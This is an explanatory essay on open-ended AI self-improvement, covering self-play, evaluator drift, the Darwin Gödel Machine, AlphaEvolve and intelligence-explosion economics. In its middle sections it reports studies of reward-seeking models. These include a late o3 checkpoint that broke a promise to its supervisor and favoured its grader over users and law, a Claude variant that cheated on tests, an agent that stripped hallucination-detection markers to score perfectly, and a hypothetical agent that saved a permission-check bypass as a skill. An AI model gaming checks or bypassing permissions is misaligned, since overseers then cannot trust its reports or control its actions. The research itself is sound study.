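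Self-play is the oldest way to do this. When AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, every improvement also gave it a stronger opponent, so its opponent was always good enough to beat it. Perfect play was the limit, but self-play can also leave weaknesses in a program that is still far from that limit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned in a similar way. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was a poor player in general. KataGo had seldom met the positions this opponent created, because its own copies did not play that way.

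Another option is to let the environment evolve. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley did this in 2019 with POET, a simulation that pairs each obstacle course with a two-legged walker. The program mutates existing courses to make new ones, discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to those that differ most from earlier courses. Walkers that do well can also move to other courses. POET solved courses that training directly on them could not, often because a walker had learned a useful gait on another course.

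But POET had only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground. In 2020 the team counted the new courses that the system both created and solved. The count levelled off with the original obstacles but kept rising when a more flexible program generated the landscape, though the new courses were still landscapes for walking.

*Absolute Zero*, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to language models. A single model sets programming puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle has a short Python program, an input and an output, and the model must work out the missing part, while a Python interpreter determines whether it is right. If the model solves a share r of its attempts at a new puzzle, its reward for setting the puzzle is

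1 − r, or zero if r is 0 or 1

so puzzles that are hard but solvable pay best. A coding model with 7 billion weights trained in this way, without any puzzles written by people, gained 5.0 points on programming tests and 15.2 on mathematics tests. Larger models gained more. On puzzles of the kind it trained on, the smallest model, with 3 billion weights, levelled off after about 200 rounds of training, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights were still improving. The reward measures difficulty and nothing else, so a puzzle that scrambles numbers in a pointless way can pay as well as one that teaches something useful.

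A start-up called Induction Labs removed the puzzles as well and let a model explore a computer terminal freely. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, the states the model reached were up to five times as varied as those reached by a fixed strategy. The company then used only this experience to train a model to simulate a terminal, and that model did better at the task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

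In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a language model write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the model searched for a program that could beat the winners of all earlier rounds. Over many rounds, this moving objective kept the winners improving, even against human-written programs they had never faced. But it also made winners from separate runs behave more and more alike, which is a bad sign for divergence.

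All these designs change the objective within a world that people have fixed, whether that is the rules of Go, a walking course, Python or the memory of a simulated computer. Changing the objective delays the plateau, possibly for a long time in Python, where programs can express almost anything, but it doesn't make the system select interesting programs.

### What an imperfect evaluator selects for

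More selection normally helps, but with an imperfect evaluator it can eventually do harm. Suppose a model trains repeatedly on its own answers that a judge accepts, and after each round its new answers have exactly the same mix as the accepted ones. At the start, 10% of its answers are good, 89% are plainly wrong and 1% are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts 80% of the good answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive ones.

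| Rounds of selection | Good answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 27% |
| 1 | 30% | 4% | 41% |
| 4 | 81% | 16% | 81% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 85% |
| 20 | 24% | 76% | 91% |

The model improves for four rounds. After that, it gets worse while its score keeps rising, because persuasive answers pass slightly more often than good ones.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* points out that a model can exploit shortcuts in its training environment even when the reward is correctly designed. For example, the model can exploit a hidden correlation between some cue and the right answer.

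Selection also spreads traits that the evaluator doesn't measure at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning obeys the Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970 to calculate how far natural selection shifts a population's average for some trait in each generation. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, T the average of s over everything the model produces, and ω the factor by which one training step changes an output's probability. Then

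ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term, selection, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely, whatever the reason. The second term covers changes in a given output's trait score. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes these 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The first term, a covariance, is then 0.05, so flattery rises from 50% to 55% of answers.

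Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion weights, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely predicted this change. Following hints did help these models earn reward, since a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. They also ran a simpler simulation in which a trait had no effect on reward but was more common among good answers. The trait still spread, unless no output had it at the start.

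### Models that side with the grader

Reward-seeking is one trait that could spread this way. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. The trait is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what users want, the model behaves just like one that aims to satisfy its users.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs to test whether they follow the grader's preferences or users' preferences. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then write code differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows. The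 team used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better.

They applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's model o3 that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later stages favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The balance changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so the later models had not simply become more sensitive to instructions from anyone. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four evaluations the team examined most closely, but smaller and mixed on the other two.

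Højmark and colleagues then gave the model a more serious choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to either break the promise or fail the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents about honesty made the difference by making it behave better. That is not very reassuring, because it suggests that the good behaviour depended on what the model expected its grader to reward. (A later section covers what this could mean for deception.)

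The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The studies used models that differ in many ways, so it isn't clear whether the amount of training, the tasks or something else explains the different results.

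Even when models learn to cheat, they may do so only in certain situations. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It readily cheated on tests but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, as the ordinary version did. It did do such things when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman suggested that models distinguish automatic graders, which they can hack, from graders that apply looser criteria, which they can only flatter.

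### Why varied training favours general strategies

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explain why more varied training could make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that fools one evaluator usually won't fool the next, but working out what the grader wants is useful for almost every task.

The reason is largely how much practice each method gets. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. Dividing them among ten environments leaves 1,000 for each, which is plenty for learning a separate method for every environment, but dividing them among 1,000 environments leaves only ten for each. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

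*Physics of RL* works this out for a choice between reward-seeking and skills specific to each environment. Each approach becomes more common when it earns more reward, and it improves faster the more the model uses it. With enough different environments, reward-seeking wins even if it is very rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more environments it needs. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives better results on average and that practice at it carries over to new environments at least as well as practice at specific skills. The mathematical model also leaves out that skill at a task may help a reward-seeker with that task. Nobody had yet measured these quantities in a real training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common,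 so that researchers can test such qualitative arguments.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that the outcome depends on how likely each pattern of thought was before selection began. Reward-seeking competes with careful reasoning, checking one's work and honesty. These also apply to many tasks, and pretraining may already have made them much more common.

Selection can also spread beneficial traits. OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction to a model's usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including ones for deception, reward hacking and health. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking. But people chose which traits to reward and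 wrote the evaluations used to detect them.

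## Accumulation: whether improvements are kept and built upon

An idea that survives selection helps later searches only if it is kept. In January 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that publicly available AI models lacked this step. They could generate ideas and judge them to some extent, but whatever a model worked out in use disappeared with its context window, the limited text it can consider at once. Training made lasting changes, but Byrnes thought these were still partly tied to what people already knew.

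Byrnes compared this with how people learn, where accumulation requires discarding bad ideas as well as keeping good ones. Someone who realises a belief makes no sense can drop it permanently, and good textbooks leave out theories that turned out to be wrong, so the next scientists start from a better position.

### Where improvements can persist

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of additional weights), tools, code and policies among the things an AI system can pass on. Five places where improvements can be kept matter most for accumulation.

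| Place | What it keeps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whatever training has taught the model | Developers usually fix them at release |
| Memory files | Facts, plans and lessons, written as text | They help only if the model finds and reads the right note |
| Tool libraries | Programs an agent has written for itself | They help only with tasks similar to earlier ones |
| Agent code | The instructions and software around the model | It does not change what the model itself knows |
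| Training data for the next model | Selected outputs and records of past work | It has no effect until someone trains that model |

Memory files, tool libraries and agent code are part of the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. Changing the harness costs far less than a training run, so most self-improving systems change only the harness. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between keeping a change and changing the procedure that produces further changes. Many current systems do only the first.

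### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The most direct test of accumulation comes from a program that rewrites its own code. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that modifies itself only after proving that the change improves it. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

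Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats five steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. *Diagnose a weakness.* Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
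3. *Modify the code.* The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. *Test the child.* It attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well.
5. *Add it to the archive.* Any child that runs and can still edit code stays, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

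Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. The original editing tool could only show or overwrite whole files, but later agents could view chosen lines and replace specific text. Some also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

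The team then removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, modifies only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, after one bad change, every later agent descended from the damaged one, and the Polyglot score did not improve. When the original agent made every change, the system still achieved well over half of its gains, so the archive mattered more than self-modification. Self-modification did help, which suggests that the better agents were also better at improving agents, but the evidence is fairly thin because the difference on Polyglot was only five tasks out of 50. Three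 runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The archive also let the search recover from setbacks. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. Similarly, the evolution of EQU in Avida had depended on a mutation that reduced fitness.

The model's weights, the benchmarks and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents all stayed fixed. The system accumulated better ways of using the same model, and some of these also helped other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. However, the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini improved the scores of the two Claude models only slightly, from 32.0% to 33.3% for one and from 35.6% to 36.8% for the other. Many of its improvements probably made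 up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not have, although Zhang and colleagues count this result as evidence that the improvements are general.

Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

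### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program search of the kind described in the first section, accumulates solutions to a problem rather than improvements to an agent. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved 10 to 20 lines of code using millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines using thousands.

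The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working agent. AlphaEvolve returns only top-ranked, correct programs to its database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

In AlphaEvolve's best-known result, edits built on one another. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which had been known since 1969. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made 15 mutations to the program that searched for such methods. Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

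The language model does not learn from any of this during a run, but Google can use the results afterwards. AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in the training of Gemini, the model that powers it, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips by May 2026. These gains reach the next model through people, who chose the problems and put the solutions into use. Whether the gains also speed up later ones is a separate question.

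### Continual Harness

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine can test each candidate from a clean start. An agent in the middle of a long task usually can't, so it has to improve as it goes. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by having Google's Gemini models play Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald. The model saw the screen and a simple text map, and began with a general prompt and no notes. At regular intervals, without restarting the game, the same model reviewed its recent play for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles. It then edited its prompt, its memory, its library of skills and its sub-agents, which are helpers with specialised instructions.

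With the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, the harness reduced the median cost of a run on Emerald from $215 to $130 and raised the share of milestones reached from 98% to 100%. Its best navigation skills initially produced routes nearly 50% longer than the best possible route, but the excess soon fell below 10%. On Pokémon Red, runs that started with the harness from an earlier run and kept editing it reached every milestone more efficiently than runs that started from nothing.

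The weakest model, Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, reached 20% of the milestones on its own and fewer with the harness, which let it edit its own prompt, notes and skills. So a system needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from accumulation.

### Systems that also change the model

Karten and colleagues then updated the weights of an open model, Google's Gemma 4, during play. After every 256 steps, a scoring model identified where Gemma had played poorly, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better actions. The software trained Gemma on these corrections and resumed from the saved game. Gemma advanced through the game in five runs, while a copy without this training never got past its starting milestone. The experiments ended before the team could establish where progress would stop. Much of the new knowledge came from Gemini, however, and the team judged that the Gemma models were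 not yet capable enough to teach themselves.

Other systems depend less on a teacher. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) mentions SEAL, a model that learns to write the training data and instructions for its own updates, and SIA, which changes the harness and the weights together. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) propose continual learning as a service, which aims to let deployed agents learn from experience while keeping their earlier abilities.

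### How much faster inherited learning is

All these systems pass on what they have learned, which genes mostly cannot do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much difference this makes in a simple model of a population in a changing environment.

In each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and an organism reproduces only if it has chosen the action that suits that state. A lineage whose members all choose the same action will eventually die out, because they all fail together. The best strategy is to split, so that the share f choosing an action equals the probability p that the action succeeds. *Growth regret* is the growth a lineage loses per generation by using any other split:

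R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a lineage that keeps f at 0.4 has a regret of 0.081, meaning it typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Lo and Zhao start with one organism in 10,000 already adapted to the new conditions and count the generations until the population's regret falls to 1% of its initial value.

| Kind of evolution | How the population adapts | Generations |
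|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The adapted lineage outbreeds the rest | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The rest also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap per generation, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, they also try a variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage starts so small. It gains about 8% per generation on the others, so it takes about 114 generations to reach half the population. Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, is faster because the whole population starts improving at once. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so reducing regret to 1% of its initial value means reducing the gap to 10%. The gap shrinks by 10% per generation, so this takes 22 generations. Agent-directed evolution also searches among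 variants. If the agent tries ten variants per generation and keeps the best, the time falls further, from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

This ranking depends on how well the population learns. With these numbers, learning beats natural selection's long-run rate only if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. The model also favors learning and search by assuming that every step moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always identifies the best variant. It has only two lineages, no mutation and one lasting change in the environment. Most importantly for open-ended innovation, the target is a single number that stays fixed after that change. The model therefore measures how fast a population can catch up with a fixed optimum, not whether it would discover anything new.

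### Drift towards the benchmark

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches that target as quickly as it would the right one, and sooner if it tries more variants. Natural selection still depends on real results, so the correctly adapted lineage eventually takes over, but this can be very slow. If the right value is 0.6 and the evaluator aims for 0.55, the adapted lineage has an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

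In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce one kind of hallucination, a model's false claims to have used a tool. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect these claims. An archive preserves this kind of trick just as it does a real improvement, and later agents can inherit it.

Drift can also happen without cheating, because a search that picks the highest scorer from many candidates partly selects for luck and for quirks of the test. The best agent gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 16.5 on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, so nearly a third of the apparent improvement disappeared. The remaining gain was real, and some improvements carried over from one benchmark to another. The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about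 twice the starting agent's score. Testing on tasks not used for selection can therefore expose drift, and regularly replacing the selection tasks can limit it, provided the new ones measure what people want.

### Degradation from training on model output

Adding a model's outputs to the next model's training data can preserve its discoveries, but it can also make later models worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

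Part of the cause is the same random loss that removes rare genes from small populations. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs contain an unusual idea and the next model trains on a random sample of 100 outputs. The chance that none contains the idea is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Later models would then have nothing to learn it from. Real training sets are much larger, but the rarest ideas are also much rarer than 1%. Training on model outputs therefore tends to lose unusual material first, which is a serious problem for a search that depends on variety.

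Keeping human data in the training data largely prevents the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the models degraded only slightly. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the error depends on whether new output replaces the old data or adds to it. In a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is n times the original error if each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If all the earlier data stay in the training set, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.6, times the original.

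Filtering reduces the share of errors in the data if the filter is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one. A proof checker removes every wrong proof. An imperfect filter isn't safe to apply indefinitely, however, because repeated selection favours the errors it misses, as the persuasive wrong answers in the previous section showed. And filtering can't restore an idea that none of the outputs contain, so developers also need old or fresh data to preserve variety.

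### Forgetting and bad memories

Training on new material can overwrite what a model already knows. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, who built SEAL, found that its performance on earlier material gradually fell as it learned more. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* cites evidence that combining several methods makes models forget less. One is to have the model generate examples of old tasks and train on them alongside the new ones. Others train it to keep giving its earlier answers, or penalise large changes to its weights. Training on model output can therefore preserve or destroy knowledge, depending on what else the training includes.

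Keeping a model's weights frozen does not prevent forgetting, either. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a change to an agent's harness, such as its memory or tools, can help with recent tasks and break something that used to work. Changes to a harness are at least easy to undo, because people can keep the old version. They can also test the new version on earlier tasks before accepting it.

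Stored mistakes can be as harmful as lost knowledge. In an earlier Pokémon project described by Karten and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool for choosing destinations from a menu, deleted an older tool to make room for it and stored an instruction to trust the new tool's output. But it called the tool in the wrong format and was stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours. Gong and colleagues describe a more serious hypothetical case, in which a coding agent finds a way round a permission check, saves it as a general repair skill and reuses it in later work. A model trained on records of that work could then learn to bypass permission checks too.

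Agents therefore need to correct their memories, which is the part of accumulation that Byrnes stressed. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), from a team at Meta, describes ReHarness, a system that uses the outcome of each task to revise the notes the agent consulted, including lessons that were too general or out of date. On three benchmarks and with three models, ReHarness did better than methods that only add notes or optimise prompts. This is a modest version of rewriting the textbook, since it corrects the agent's notes but not what the model learned in training.

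### How far the claim still holds

Agents now routinely build on work that no longer fits in a context window, so Byrnes's claim, taken literally, is out of date. The largest example is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved that a smooth external force can make a solution break down in finite time. According to Lo and Zhao, the agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones for about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and checking the proof in Lean.

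But Byrnes was asking for a system that keeps improving its understanding in any field, including those without a checker, while nobody gives it better training. People have done this, but no system described here has, and the results suggest that a harness alone may not be enough. Flash-Lite could not benefit from its own notes, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model. Notes and tools can store what a model has found, but the ability to recognise a promising idea is mostly in the weights. As long as the weights change only when developers train a new model, a system can keep adding to its results without getting much better at judging them.

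## Growth: whether each improvement speeds up the next

Improvements that are kept produce growth only if each one brings the next sooner, even as the remaining ones get harder to find. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time was too small to do this. The calculation that AlphaEvolve sped up could have taken only about 5% of the training time originally, so even making it instantaneous would have saved at most about 5%.

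### The feedback condition

Economists describe research with a simple formula. Let S be the quality of AI software, for example how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computation, and let L be research effort. The growth rate of S is then

g = k Lᵃ S⁻ᵇ

where k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly further improvements get harder as the software gets better. With a fixed number of researchers, S rises, S⁻ᵇ falls and growth slows down.

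If AI does the research, better software also increases research effort. Suppose L rises in proportion to S, so that software twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), which rises with S if a/b is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.75, the ratio is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 11% more time than the last. These small differences compound. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this long:

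| Doubling of software quality | a/b = 1.2 | a/b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Fifth | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

At a ratio of 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in just under 15 years, so it must stop applying before then. A ratio below 1 rules out an explosion because growth keeps slowing, but at 0.8 the software still becomes about 1,000 times better in 17 years without any human researchers.

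### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate a/b from the history of AI research. When software improves at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if both triple every year, the ratio is 1.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. At Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled a case in which AI does all the research and the amount of computation stays fixed. They used values of the ratio from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement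 learning and language models also fall on both sides of 1, largely because researchers cannot measure effort or software quality well.

A later paper avoids the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split the feedback into three factors, and growth sustains its own acceleration if their product is above 1:

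- The return to research corresponds to a/b. They set it at 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 if capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- The response of research effort to capability is the hardest to measure. It has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

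One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. To see how close AI was to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is probably too high, but even if it is right, the gain is only 9% per point. The product of the three factors would then be about 0.56, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger.

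This conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. The paper lists estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency from 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) to tenfold (all stages of training). With a tenfold gain and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. With a 2.5-fold gain (pretraining at the largest scale), the threshold rises to 18%. Current estimates vary too much to show whether the feedback is strong enough.

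### Whether experiments hold research back

AI researchers need computation to test their ideas, and better software does not automatically supply it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the company has no more chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested.

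The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has used a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. If the formula is right and the supply of chips stays fixed, the effective exponent on AI labour is 0.55a, so growth accelerates only if a/b exceeds about 1.8. In a more pessimistic version, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs, so extra labour alone adds nothing.

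*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computation. One of its two models implies that labour can do so fairly easily. The other, which accounts for the increasingly expensive experiments on the largest AI models, implies that it can't.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Another is that AI may learn to choose experiments better, which Steven Byrnes calls discernment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

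Cheaper small experiments help less if the best ideas work only in large models. Some recent improvements in algorithms do appear to save far more computation at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computation used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more computation. But they also point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

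Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps each take half the time in a training run. Making one ten times as fast cuts the total time to 55% of the original, and making it infinitely fast cuts it only to 50%. Growth speeds up for a while and then depends entirely on the other step. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones for people.

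The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of what AI agents could achieve by July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two in about two years, in 82 steps. Six models working alone could each spend up to $10,000 on improving an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making it about 1% and 1.5% faster respectively. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Models have improved a lot since then, and the volunteers had already found most of the easy gains before the test began.

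AI research might also accelerate without matching progress in other abilities, such as running a company or developing a new scientific theory. It is easy to check whether code runs faster, so reinforcement learning can train models to speed up code well, and those gains may help produce still faster code. Such a process would have growth with little divergence, like the single structure that took over the larger grids in Hash Chemistry. It could still lead to broader progress, for example if it produced a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

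In a note, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) conclude that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How fast AI is improving

One common measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. The pace has increased since early 2025, when METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

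Time horizons for individual models are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks used to measure horizons are also tidier than most work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models complete much shorter tasks there than the charts imply. The length of real tasks that models could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

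Pretraining loss measures something more basic, how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. It measured the loss on some of its own code that the models had not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 1 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.5 gives about 1.6.

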